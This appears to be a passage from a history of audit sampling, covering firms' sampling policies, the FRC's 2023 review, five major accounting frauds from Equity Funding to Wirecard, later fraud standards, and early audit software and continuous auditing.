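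A fairly small bias in selecting a sample can make it much less reliable. Suppose an auditor tests 59 orders, the number needed to rule out a 5% deviation rate, but is half as likely to pick an unapproved order as any other because unapproved orders tend to have untidy files. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of a clean sample rises from 4.8% to about 22%. The auditor would need about 116 orders to bring that chance back to 5%, but would not know this, because nobody measures the bias.

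### What large firms did from 1980 to 2015

Practice has swung between statistical and non-statistical sampling. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, cite a 1980 article as evidence that almost all firms then used statistical approaches, and a 1992 paper as evidence that almost all used non-statistical ones. This is hard to reconcile with the research Toh cites, in which statistical sampling gained ground only in the 1980s. The accounts may differ partly because some authors described firms' policies and others described what staff did. Swearingen and Hansen, in *Statistical and Non-Statistical Samples*, complained that people had discussed the costs and benefits of statistical sampling at length but had rarely asked why auditors kept using non-statistical sampling.

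Christensen and colleagues asked the sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international firms open-ended questions. For tests of controls, the firms split evenly between statistical and non-statistical methods. For tests of details, four of the six emphasised statistical methods, mostly monetary-unit sampling.

| | Tests of controls | Tests of details |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 90–95% at most firms, 60–90% at one | from 30–63% up to about 95%, depending on risk |
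| Tolerable limit | 5–10% deviation rate | performance materiality or less |
| Errors expected | usually none | from none to 20% of tolerable misstatement |
| Sample size | 22 to 59 | mostly 10 to 100 |

The low confidence levels for tests of details follow Stringer's logic. One firm allowed 30% when inherent and control risk were low and analytical procedures were effective, but required 95% for a significant risk when controls and analytical procedures gave no support.

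All six firms allowed haphazard selection for tests of details, but three required a larger sample when it was used. The AICPA's guide suggests an increase of 10% to 50% for firms with such a requirement. For tests of controls, five firms allowed haphazard selection and only one required a larger sample. Even a 50% increase would not offset the bias in the example of the untidy files, which required almost twice as many orders.

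Two firms let auditors double the sample for a control test after finding a deviation and accept the control if they found no more. With a first sample of 22 and a true deviation rate of 10%, this raises the risk of accepting the control from 9.8% to 12.2%. An expert at another firm said its auditors rarely extended a sample because they would probably find more deviations.

The experts described misstatements as the hardest part of sampling for their staff. All the firms generally required auditors to project them to the population, but one expert said most auditors could not reproduce the calculation by hand. Policies differed on anomalies, which are misstatements that the auditor considers unique and does not project. One firm banned treating misstatements as anomalies, while another allowed it without consultation outside the audit team.

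Classifying a misstatement as an anomaly can change the result of the test. In the earlier example, if the auditor calls customer C's overstatement an anomaly and the company corrects it, the upper limit falls to just under the tolerable £1.2 million and the balance passes.

### What 25 clean items show

In its 2023 review, the FRC examined the methods of seven large British firms and working papers from eight inspections. For a control that operates several times a day, the firms' sample sizes ranged from 10 to 60 items when the auditor expected no deviations, though both extremes were for special cases. Two firms used 25 items if they expected no deviations and 40 if they allowed for one.

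If 25 items are all clean, the calculation for the upper limit at 90% confidence is

(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.10, so *p* = 8.8%

If a sample of 25 items contains no deviations, the auditor can conclude with 90% confidence that the control fails less than about 9% of the time. At 95% confidence the limit is 11.3%. A control that operates 12,000 times a year and fails 1,000 times would still pass this test about 11% of the time. A sample of 40 items with one deviation gives a limit of 9.4% at 90% confidence, so it is roughly equivalent to 25 items with none. At the same confidence level, 10 items with no deviations give a limit of 21%, and 60 give 3.8%.

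Samples of less frequent controls are much smaller. According to the FRC, firms tested two to four occurrences of a monthly control, in line with the AICPA's guide. If the control failed in three months of the year, an auditor who picked two months at random would miss all three failures 55% of the time, and one who picked four would miss them 25% of the time. Such tests can show that a control exists and usually works, but they show little about how often it fails. One of the seven firms used no statistical model to set its sample sizes for controls.

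### Confidence levels by risk

For tests of details, the firms set a confidence level for each category of risk and required auditors to reach it using all their evidence together:

| Risk of the balance | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% |
| High | 80–90% |
| Medium | 70% |
| Low | 33–50% |

The FRC explains 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. Leslie wanted this probability, but a sample alone cannot provide it because it also depends on how common material misstatements are in similar balances. If 10% of similar balances are materially misstated and the audit work misses 5% of those, a balance that passes the audit still has a 0.6% risk of material misstatement. That risk rises to 31% if 90% of similar balances are materially misstated.

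The FRC's definition also makes the lowest category absurd, because a firm that required 33% confidence would be accepting a two-in-three chance that the balance was materially wrong. The percentages make more sense as the chance that the auditor's work would reveal a material misstatement if one existed. At 33%, the work would miss 67% of such misstatements, which leaves an audit risk of 4.7% if inherent risk is 7%. The risk is that low only if the auditor was right to call the balance low-risk.

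### Adding 60% to 30%

Many firms also assign percentages to other evidence. The FRC reports ranges of 40% to 60% for analytical procedures and 20% to 60% for data analytics. In its illustration, auditors reach the 90% confidence needed for a high-risk balance by adding 60% from tests of controls to 30% from tests of details.

Under the product rule, these figures do not reach 90%. Controls with 60% confidence miss 40% of misstatements, and a sample with 30% confidence misses 70% of those:

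0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28

The combined confidence is 72%. To reach 90%, the sampling risk has to be 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%, so the sample needs 75% confidence. In the FRC's £31.5 million case, that means testing 37 items instead of 10. Adding confidence levels can also give impossible answers, such as 120% for an auditor who obtained 60% from analytical procedures and 60% from data analytics.

The 30% can be defended if it is read as a share of all misstatements. Of every 100 misstatements, controls stop 60 and the sample has to catch 30 of the other 40, which leaves 10. But 30 out of 40 is 75%, so the auditor still has to plan the sample at 75% confidence. The diagram is generic and based on the methods of all seven firms, so it does not prove that any firm's software adds percentages. But the FRC wanted to help company directors on audit committees understand how auditors gather evidence, and the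 diagram is a poor guide for them.

### How audit teams used the methods

The FRC found no significant deficiencies in the firms' written methods. When it entered identical inputs into the firms' calculators, the sample sizes were almost the same. The problems arose when audit teams chose the inputs.

Several teams had claimed more evidence from other procedures than they had obtained, and so tested too few items to reach a conclusion. Most gave little or no explanation for the figure they had entered. Suppose a team needs 95% confidence in the £31.5 million case and claims 60% from controls and 50% from analytical procedures. The product rule then allows a sample of 37 items. If the controls and analytical procedures actually provide no evidence, a sample of 37 with no misstatements gives only 76% confidence, and the risk of missing a material misstatement is 24% instead of 5%. Two other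 teams had tested more items than they needed.

In several reviews, the team entered "Random" in the calculator but selected the items haphazardly. In some cases the projection of errors may have been inaccurate as a result, and the teams did not properly consider bias. All seven firms agreed to consider making random selection the preferred method in their guidance. Other teams confused a test of whether a report was reliable with a test of the amounts in it. They checked only enough items to test the report's reliability, for example 15 instead of 40, but drew a conclusion about the amounts.

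Some firms had trouble explaining their own sampling methods. Their sample sizes came from statistical models that colleagues had developed years or decades earlier, often outside Britain, and three firms relied heavily on their global offices to answer the FRC's questions. Auditors who do not know how a sample size was derived would find it harder to notice when it does not suit a particular audit.

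The FRC did not have full access to the audit files and did not judge the quality of the eight audits, so its findings show what can go wrong but not how often. Smaller firms may do worse. When it published the review, the FRC (2023) said its inspectors had repeatedly found problems with sampling at these firms. ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, reports in *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling* that it regularly finds that the firms it visits cap their sample sizes, a practice that large firms generally no longer allow. If the calculation calls for 79 items and the firm stops at 30, a clean result gives about 68% confidence instead of 95%.

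## Frauds that audit samples missed, 1973 to 2020

In five large frauds that came to light between 1973 and 2020, sample size usually mattered less than whether managers knew which items the auditors would pick and whether managers controlled the evidence. Still, an auditor who caps a sample at 30 items is more likely to miss a fraud.

### What 79 selections can reach

Suppose that false entries make up 2% of the £31.5 million in the FRC's test case, or £630,000. The chance that 79 monetary-unit selections include at least one false pound is

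1 − 0.98⁷⁹ = 80%

The chance is the same whether the £630,000 consists of 126 false entries of £5,000 or 12,600 of £50. An auditor who looks only at entries of £10,000 or more will find none in either case.

Forged documents lower the 80% chance of detection to 55% if the auditor recognises only half of the false entries, and to 15% if the auditor recognises one in ten. The false £630,000 is also about half of the £1.2 million misstatement that the auditor can tolerate in this case, so the sample of 79 was not designed to catch it. The false amounts in the five real cases were much larger.

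### Equity Funding: files forged to order

Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company, sold life insurance and mutual fund shares as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan from the company, and use the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. The company recorded these loans as assets, and from about 1964 managers added fictitious loans to raise reported profits and the share price.

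Later, staff also invented insurance policies and sold them to other insurers, which paid about 80% of the first year's premium in cash and expected to receive most of the premiums in later years. Because the policyholders did not exist, Equity Funding had to pay those premiums itself, and it raised the money by inventing more policies. The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) puts the fictitious and inflated assets at $143.4 million when the company went bankrupt in April 1973. Of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books at the end of 1972, $2.1 billion was false.

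The auditors tested the loans by selecting 2,000 from a computer listing and writing to the borrowers. The company had about 20,000 real customers in the programme but claimed 50,000. *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973) reports that staff made up the difference by listing real loans more than once. They also left the first two digits off each five-digit loan number. This left only 1,000 possible numbers for 50,000 lines, so repeated numbers did not look suspicious.

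Most of the lines the auditors picked therefore led to a real borrower with a real file. The fraudsters had a problem only when the auditors picked the same loan twice. If half the loans appeared twice on the list and half three times, a random sample of 2,000 lines would include only about 60 such repeats. Someone involved in the fraud obtained the auditors' selection, used the computer to find the repeats, and replaced their names and addresses with others. Some of these belonged to friends, who sent back the confirmations.

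A larger random sample would have made this much harder. With 10,000 lines, there would have been about 1,500 repeats, or 24 times as many from a sample five times the size. Software could have found every repeat if the auditors had insisted on a list with full loan numbers and names. The auditors could also have added up the individual loan records and compared the total with the ledger. Grosman (1976) recalled in *How to audit a known fraud* that when Touche Ross carried out its audit after the collapse, the ledger showed $108 million of these loans but the detailed computer file contained only $43 million.

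The false insurance policies needed more forgery. Staff generally waited until the auditors had named a random selection of policies to examine, then forged the applications, medical reports and copies of the policies they had asked for.

About two-thirds of the insurance was false. If the false policies were about as large as the real ones, a random sample of five would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one false policy. An auditor could have exposed it just by contacting the supposed policyholder. But Fred Levin, the company's second-in-command, had always forbidden auditors to do this, saying it would upset the salesmen, and professional guidance did not require it.

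One sample did reveal problems. Ranger National, an insurer that had taken on many of Equity Funding's policies, sent accountants from Peat, Marwick, Mitchell to check them. On their second visit, in 1971, more than 20% of the sample had problems such as missing files. The accountants wrote to the salesmen instead of the policyholders, and 49 of 66 letters came back with confirmations. On the third visit, Equity Funding's managers said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and did not return. A larger sample would have added little, because this one had already shown serious problems.

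The company also claimed to own $24 million of bonds held at a Chicago bank. Staff rented an office under a name similar to the bank's, and a company officer went there to collect and sign the auditors' confirmation request.

In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, whom the company had fired the month before, told New York regulators and a stock analyst about the fraud. The auditors then telephoned people listed as policyholders in suspicious parts of the records. Only six of the 35 they reached confirmed their policies.

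The AICPA's committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. The AICPA had an interest in finding its own standards adequate, and the committee did not examine what the auditors had done. But the criminal case against the parent company's auditors supports the committee's conclusion. In *United States v. Weiner* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions of three of them. Their working papers contained no confirmation requests for some of the loans and the shares pledged for them. One of the three, Solomon Block, had told his staff not to pursue areas they wanted to investigate further.

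Haskins & Sells, where Stringer had developed monetary-unit sampling, audited the insurance subsidiary until 1971. The firm considered the premiums from the parent company the best proof that policyholders existed. The parent's managers were running the fraud, so the premiums were not independent evidence.

After the collapse, Touche Ross wrote to every policyholder in the files. Many people with valid policies did not reply despite the publicity, and Grosman was surprised that the response was not significantly higher than in a normal audit. Auditors who send confirmations to a whole population still have to find out which of the people who don't reply are real.

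### Phar-Mor: four stores out of 129

Phar-Mor, an Ohio-based discount drugstore chain, lost money by underselling Wal-Mart. The television investigation *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) reported that the company's president, Mickey Monus, crossed out the results and wrote in profits. His finance staff then had to make the accounts match. To hide one $12 million loss, they added about $93,000 of imaginary value to the stock of each of 129 stores. When the company filed for bankruptcy in 1992, it needed about $500 million to erase its losses.

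The auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, attended the stock count at only four of the 129 stores. They also told the company months in advance which four they would visit, so managers could make sure the records there were correct and put the false stock elsewhere.

If the other 125 stores had false stock, an unannounced visit to one randomly chosen store would have had a 97% chance of reaching one of them. The chance of four such visits reaching only the four clean stores is about one in 11 million. Visiting 40 stores instead of four would not have helped if the company had known in advance which 40 would be visited.

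The auditors would also have had to check prices. Phar-Mor might value a six-pack of Coke at $2.30 when it sold for $1.98, and counting the packs would not reveal the error. To test the value, an auditor has to compare it with a supplier's invoice and the selling price. Software could have made that comparison for every product if the auditors had obtained reliable price data, but it could not have shown whether the goods were on the shelves.

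The fraud was discovered because Monus was also taking money from Phar-Mor to support a basketball league he had founded. A travel agent who received a company cheque for the league's expenses showed it to her landlord, a Phar-Mor investor, who alerted the chief executive. Once the auditors began asking about the cheques, the accounting manager told them about the rest of the fraud.

Coopers' lawyer defended the firm by calling an accountant a watchdog, not a bloodhound, a phrase Lord Justice Lopes had used nearly a century earlier. He added that it is very hard to get around senior managers who set out to fool their auditors. This is a fair point about forged documents, but a weaker excuse for the firm's telling those managers which stores its auditors would visit.

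Investors sued, and a jury found against Coopers. In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that there was enough evidence for most of the jury's findings, including that Coopers had been reckless and that an audit done to professional standards would have discovered the fraud. The judge called the evidence on the state-law fraud claims an exceedingly close question, but stressed that he could not overturn a verdict merely because he might have decided differently. He threw out claims based on the audits of 1984 to 1986 because the investors had not shown that the accounts for those years were materially wrong.

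### HealthSouth: entries too small to examine

HealthSouth ran rehabilitation and surgery clinics across the United States. When its profits fell short of what Wall Street expected, accounting staff made up the difference with false entries. In March 2003 the SEC announced a complaint (*Commission Action Seeks Injunction, Money Penalties, Officer and Director Bar*) alleging that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999, and its assets by at least $800 million. Prosecutors later estimated that the company had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion from 1996 to 2002.

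Staff often recorded the other side of a false entry as new property or equipment at one of the clinics. According to the SEC's complaint, they knew that the auditors, Ernst & Young, questioned a clinic's additions only above a certain dollar amount, and they kept the false additions below it. A former bookkeeper, Michael Vines, reportedly put the threshold at $5,000.

Ignoring small additions is reasonable when they are honest and add up to little, but these added up to a great deal. Staff would have needed more than 160,000 additions of less than $5,000 to build the whole $800 million. The auditors could have examined twice as many large additions without examining any of these small ones.

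Monetary-unit sampling would almost certainly have selected some of HealthSouth's $800 million in false assets, which made up about 10% of its recorded assets. If a tenth of a population's value is false, 30 random selections have a 96% chance of including a false item, and 79 selections will include about eight on average.

It is less certain that Ernst & Young would have recognised them. The SEC alleged that when the auditors questioned one addition in the audit for 2000, staff altered a real invoice for equipment at another clinic to match it. They could probably have done the same for a few more items, but producing eight convincing invoices at short notice would have been riskier. An auditor could also have gone to the clinic and asked to see the equipment.

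Software that sorted every addition by size might have shown unusually many just below the threshold. That pattern can be innocent, for example if managers need approval to spend more than $5,000, so auditors would still have had to check some items against evidence that HealthSouth's accountants did not control.

The scheme collapsed in March 2003, when Weston Smith, a former finance chief, went to federal prosecutors. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005, but a judge later held him liable in a civil case.

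Ernst & Young presented itself as a victim when it sued HealthSouth in 2005. According to Accounting Today's *E&Y Files Suit Against HealthSouth*, the firm cited testimony that executives had faked documents to deceive it. The altered invoice supports that defence for the items the auditors examined. But staff did not need to forge documents for most of the false additions, because they expected the auditors never to ask about them.

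### WorldCom: entries the outside auditors did not see

WorldCom was one of the largest American telephone companies. Its biggest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry its customers' calls. Such fees are an expense of the period in which the calls take place. From early 2001, senior finance staff recorded part of them as long-term assets, as though the company had spent the money on building its network. This removed about $3.85 billion from reported expenses over five quarters.

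WorldCom's board commissioned an inquiry. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries and explained why the auditors, Arthur Andersen, had missed them. Andersen concentrated on identifying risks and assessing WorldCom's controls, and did relatively little testing of individual entries. WorldCom's staff refused its requests for access to the computerised general ledger and altered some documents before handing them over. Andersen did not tell the board's audit committee about this lack of cooperation.

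Andersen also relied on analytical procedures that compared one period with the next. WorldCom's finance staff chose their false entries to keep line costs at about 42% of revenue, so this comparison showed nothing unusual. In terms of the audit risk model, Andersen counted the comparison as reducing the risk of missing a misstatement, although the fraud was designed to pass it.

WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries in the spring of 2002 while reviewing spending on long-term assets. BTW Media attributes their success to direct access to the system that recorded journal entries, where they could search for very large round amounts. When asked, the accounting staff could not produce documents to support the transfers. Cooper's team took its findings to the audit committee and to KPMG, which had by then replaced Andersen. The company announced the misstatement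 on 25 June 2002.

A routine monetary-unit sample of the additions to long-term assets would very probably have found this fraud too. If Andersen had set a tolerable misstatement of $300 million, the sampling interval at 95% confidence would have been about $100 million, and the sample would have included every entry at least that large. The fraudsters had no invoices ready to support the entries. Andersen missed them because it did not obtain the full ledger and did not test the additions closely enough without it.

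Melvin Dick, the partner who had led Andersen's audit of WorldCom, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2002 that the firm had asked WorldCom's senior finance managers whether they had made any significant entries outside the normal accounting process, and that they had said no. He also said that the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, never told the auditors about the transfers. If Dick's account is right, Sullivan misled Andersen, but auditors should not rely on a manager who has made false entries to disclose them. In a later settled case, the SEC made findings against a former Andersen partner on the WorldCom audit, criticising the treatment of fraud risk and the testing of property and line costs.

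### Wirecard: cash that did not exist

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. Its shares were worth €24 billion at their peak in 2018. It said that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held its share of the money in escrow accounts. According to ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that the €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in these accounts was missing. The sum was about a quarter of its total assets. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later. EY, formerly Ernst & Young, had given its accounts clean opinions for close to a decade.

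Wirecard claimed to hold the €1.9 billion in a few bank accounts, so an auditor could check all of them by writing to each bank, without sampling. For several years EY instead accepted documents from the trustee and from Wirecard. The Irish Times (2024) reported that EY had failed to request crucial account information from a bank in Singapore where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums. A review for the German parliament, led by Martin Wambach, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on several key questions.

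Journalists at the *Financial Times* had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's business for years when the company appointed KPMG in October 2019 to carry out a special investigation. In its *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the partner companies' revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real. Alexander Geschonneck, who led the work, later told members of parliament that there were no bank documents for the accounts for those years. According to the NZ Herald, he said KPMG's checks were "not rocket science" and EY had not done them.

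By the time EY audited the 2019 accounts, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY contacted their head offices in June 2020, both replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. EY then refused to sign the accounts.

EY described the Wirecard case as an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries. Its global chairman later wrote that the firm had ultimately uncovered the fraud and regretted not doing so sooner. EY did eventually uncover it, but the check that exposed the false accounts was a standard one that the firm could have made years earlier. APAS, the German audit regulator, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*. APAS found "grave" and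 "repeated" breaches of professional duty. EY did not challenge the decision in court, but PYMNTS reported that the firm did not accept the findings.

Software that tested every record in Wirecard's ledger might well have found nothing wrong, because the false revenue, the false cash and the trustee's statements could all have matched. Data on the partner companies' transactions would have helped only if it came from an independent source, such as the card networks or the merchants who had supposedly made the sales.

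### Which methods would have worked

The five frauds had different main causes, although most of them involved more than one:

| Case | Main reason the tests failed | Would a larger random sample have exposed it? | Would testing every record have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding | Forged support for selected items | Probably for the loans; for the policies, only with direct contact | Yes for the loans, with full names and numbers |
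| Phar-Mor | Predictable selection | Only if the auditors kept it secret | Only with a physical count or reliable prices |
| HealthSouth | Known size threshold | Probably, if auditors saw through altered invoices | It might have raised suspicion |
| WorldCom | Limited access to the ledger | Yes, even a small one | Yes |
| Wirecard | False population backed by false evidence | No | No, without evidence from the banks |

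Forged support and a false population can look alike because both involve fake documents. At HealthSouth, the clinics and most of their equipment were real, so auditors could have compared the false additions with genuine ones. At Wirecard, all the escrow accounts were false. An auditor could have examined every account, found that the records all agreed with each other, and still been wrong about the whole €1.9 billion.

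Limited access is easier to detect because the auditor knows when a request has been refused. Levin's ban on contacting policyholders and WorldCom's refusal to open its ledger were themselves warnings. An auditor who cannot get essential evidence can take the matter to the board, and can decline to give a clean opinion if the board does not help.

A search of the company's records exposed the fraud only at WorldCom. Former insiders exposed Equity Funding and HealthSouth, and a stray cheque exposed Phar-Mor. At Wirecard, EY contacted the banks directly only after years of press reports and a second firm's investigation. These cases cannot show how often audit samples fail, because a fraud that auditors catch in its first year rarely becomes famous, but they do show that a much larger sample would still have missed several expensive frauds.

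### Rules on surprise and on journal entries

According to *Audit Standards and Fraud Discovery*, until 1989 American accountants tried to limit their liability by issuing standards that disclaimed responsibility for discovering fraud, while courts and regulators increasingly held them accountable for it. In February 1997 the AICPA issued SAS 82, which required auditors to assess the risk of fraud in every audit. It included unannounced stock counts only as an example of a possible response, though they would have addressed the problem at Phar-Mor.

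SAS 99, which followed in October 2002, went further by requiring auditors to make some of their testing unpredictable from year to year. They could visit locations without warning, change the timing of their work, use a different sampling method, or test balances they would normally consider too small or too safe. Testing small balances addresses the weakness at HealthSouth, where staff had learned what the auditors ignored.

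SAS 99 also required auditors to test journal entries and other adjustments for signs that managers had overridden the controls. The AICPA had published a draft in February 2002, before Cooper's team found the entries at WorldCom, so that case did not prompt the rule, though the rule would have applied well there. The PCAOB's current version, *AS 2401*, tells auditors to consider entries in seldom-used accounts, entries by people who do not normally make them, end-of-period entries with little or no explanation, and entries in round numbers. Britain's standard on fraud, *ISA (UK) 240*, also requires both unpredictability and tests of journal entries.

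The rules do not specify how many entries to test, and they depend on the auditor having the complete ledger. A search for large round amounts would have picked out WorldCom's entries but not additions of $4,900 at HealthSouth. Auditors therefore need to vary what they search for, or add a random sample of the entries that no search flagged.

Random selection makes it hard for managers to predict which items an auditor will choose, but they find out when the auditor asks for the files. At Equity Funding, the wait between the request and the handover gave staff enough time to forge a medical report. An auditor can reduce this risk by taking files directly from the cabinet or computer system, and by asking for them at the last moment.

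None of this would have revealed that Wirecard's cash was missing, because finding that out required a reply from the banks. In 2023 the PCAOB adopted a tighter standard on confirmation, which requires auditors to confirm cash held by a third party or get the information directly from a knowledgeable outside source. Auditors must also choose which items to confirm, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly.

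## Audit software and continuous auditing, 1967 to 2012

When Equity Funding collapsed in 1973, auditors already had software that could search a whole list of loans for duplicates. Haskins & Sells had introduced one such program, Auditape, in 1967. Such software made it affordable again to check every entry, as some Victorian auditors had done, but only for tests that compare one computer record with another.

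### Auditape and its rivals

By the late 1960s many companies kept their ledgers on magnetic tape. An auditor could print the tape and test the printout by hand, or pay a programmer to write a program for that client. Auditape was a cheaper option. *Generalized Computer Audit Programs* describes it as a set of ready-made audit routines for people with no special knowledge of computers or programming languages. The auditor specified how the client laid out its records, for example that the first eight characters held the customer number, and chose which routines to run. *50 years ago in* reprints a passage in which an early user liked being able to take information straight from the tape instead of searching through "voluminous printouts".

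Auditape ran only on compatible computers, which ruled out some large audits. In 1969 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US government spending, tried it on copies of tapes from the Federal Housing Administration, a mortgage insurer. GAO (1976) reported that Auditape did not suit the agency's computer, so its staff began developing their own programs.

Other accounting firms wrote their own audit software. The thesis *A comparative analysis of Haskins and Sells' "Auditape"* (1972) compares Auditape with Peat, Marwick, Mitchell's System 2170 and Alexander Grant's Audassist, and notes that the large firms had developed such tools independently of one another.

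### Checks on every record

A program that takes a hundredth of a second per record can check a million entries in less than three hours, while a Victorian clerk would have needed about 2,800 hours to tick them.

The simplest routine adds up the file. This repeats the old work of casting and also shows whether the auditor has received the whole ledger. An auditor should run this check first, because finding no errors in an incomplete file, such as Equity Funding's loan file, proves little.

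To find duplicates, the program sorts payments by supplier, invoice number and amount, then compares each line with the next. To find gaps, it sorts documents that the company numbers itself, such as cheques, and lists every missing number. Both tests also flag innocent items, because a supplier may reuse an invoice number each January and a clerk may tear up a spoiled cheque.

Matching compares two files. If the furniture maker has left ten of its 1,000 shipped orders out of the sales ledger, a program that checks every dispatch note against the ledger will list all ten. A random sample of 60 dispatch notes would probably include none of them. Matching will not find a false sale backed by a false dispatch note.

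The same software could draw samples, including monetary-unit samples, for auditors to check by hand.

Auditors also had to consider errors in the client's own programs, since a program that calculates a discount wrongly will do so every time. Van den Heuvel, in *Evolution of IT auditing in a nutshell*, lists integrated test facilities among the early tools. With one of these, an auditor sets up an imaginary customer in the client's live system, enters orders for it and compares the resulting bills with the correct amounts. The auditor then has to remove the imaginary sales from the accounts. Parallel simulation avoids this by running the client's real data through a separate program that the auditor controls and comparing its results with the client's. Both methods can reveal a faulty calculation, but not whether a real customer placed the order.

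### Predicting a balance with regression

Computers also made it easier to predict what a balance should be. Stringer, who had devised the monetary-unit plan, helped bring regression into auditing in the 1970s. Regression fits a line to past figures, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the figures.

For the furniture maker, the auditor might use 36 earlier months of sales and find that

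monthly revenue = £50,000 + £900 × orders shipped

with a typical gap of £30,000 between the line and the recorded figure. The company ships 1,000 orders in March, so the prediction is £950,000. If the ledger shows £1,070,000, the gap is £120,000, or four times the typical one, and the auditor asks why.

The reason may be innocent, such as a price rise or a sale of expensive furniture to one large hotel. If the gaps follow the normal distribution, random variation alone will produce a gap of more than twice the typical size in about one month in 22.

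False entries small enough to pass the monthly test can still show up over a year. If a manager adds £40,000 of false sales each month, each addition is only 1.3 times the typical gap of £30,000, but the total after 12 months is £480,000. Random gaps partly cancel out. If one month's gap does not affect the next, their typical total over the year is £30,000 × √12, or about £104,000, which is less than a quarter of the false sales.

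This fails if the manager was already adding £40,000 a month during the 36 months the auditor used to fit the line. The £50,000 in the formula would then be £90,000, and the false sales would look normal. Managers can also adjust their false entries to fit the expected pattern, as WorldCom's finance staff did with line costs.

### First digits and Benford's law

In many sets of figures that range from small to very large amounts, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford tested it on a large collection of data in 1938. According to what is now called Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with digit *d* is

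log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

or 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9.

Steady growth is one explanation for why so many figures begin with 1. At 10% a year, a company's sales take 7.3 years to grow from £1 million to £2 million, but only 1.1 years to grow from £9 million to £10 million. Growing from £1 million to £10 million takes 24.2 years in total, so sales begin with 1 for 30% of that time.

The accounting researcher Mark Nigrini promoted Benford's law as an audit test in the 1990s. People who invent amounts may use some digits too often, and so may people who keep payments just below a limit. To test the first two digits, the auditor uses the same formula with a two-digit number, such as 49, in place of *d*. The expected share for 49 is 0.88%, or 88 of 10,000 payments, and random variation would rarely change that count by more than about 19. If 160 of the payments begin with 49, the auditor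 might suspect that someone is splitting purchases to stay below a £5,000 approval limit.

But a £49 monthly phone bill for each of six managers would add 72 payments a year and explain the excess. Numbers that a company assigns in order, such as cheque numbers, need not follow the law, and amounts in a narrow range, such as the prices of hotel rooms that all cost between £80 and £120, do not follow it either. In a very large ledger, even a trivial difference from the law can be too big to put down to chance.

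The test can also miss large frauds. Ten false entries among 10,000 barely change the digit counts, however much money they involve. If Equity Funding's staff had listed every real loan the same number of times, each digit's share would have stayed the same.

### Software inside the client's system

Auditors usually ran these tests after the year end, when a dishonest payment might be months old. Some researchers wanted to automate the tests and run them as a company recorded each transaction or soon after, an approach that became known as continuous auditing.

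In 1989 the accounting researchers Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside a company's own accounting programs. When a clerk enters a transaction, the module checks it against conditions the auditor has set and copies any record that meets them to a separate audit file. For example, the module might copy every payment above £10,000 that lacks a second approval.

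An embedded module can test controls and amounts together and captures a record before anyone can alter or delete it. Groomer and Murthy showed how to build such modules in a relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but they did not report a trial on a company's real accounts.

The company's programmers can switch off the module or change the code around it. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, adds that software probes can slow down a large system, so auditors should install them when the company is replacing or changing the system anyway. An outside auditor would have to help design the client's software years before using the results.

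Vasarhelyi also concluded from preliminary experiments that checking each transaction separately was not enough. A manager who can approve purchases of up to $1,000 might split one of $4,000 into five orders of $800. Each order is under the limit, so the software has to group orders by manager, supplier and date to find the pattern. It will also flag a manager who really needed to make five separate purchases.

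### AT&T's monitoring system

Miklos Vasarhelyi led a project at AT&T Bell Laboratories that avoided most of these problems by keeping the software outside the company's accounting system. He and Fern Halper described the resulting system, the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018). AT&T's internal auditors wanted to monitor huge, paperless systems such as the one that billed telephone calls.

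The billing system ran on mainframe computers, which already printed daily reports for managers. AT&T added an instruction to send copies of selected reports to another computer. A program there checked for new reports about every ten minutes and mailed them to the auditors' workstation, where other programs extracted the needed figures and stored them in a database. The auditors saw the results on flowcharts of the billing process and could click through to more detail.

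CPAS therefore measured totals and counts, not individual calls. One analysis compared the amounts entering and leaving the billing process. If $10.0 million of charges came in, the system rejected $0.2 million because of errors, and the amount held back for later rose by $0.3 million, the bills sent out should total $9.5 million. If they totaled $9.1 million, $0.4 million was unaccounted for.

Auditors could also predict one stage of the process from another. In Vasarhelyi's fictitious example, tapes of call records arrive from local telephone companies, with an average of 2.3 tapes to a dataset and 130,000 calls in each dataset. Calls cost an average of $0.71, and 47% of them get a 25% discount. Each tape should therefore produce bills of

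(130,000 / 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) = about $35,400

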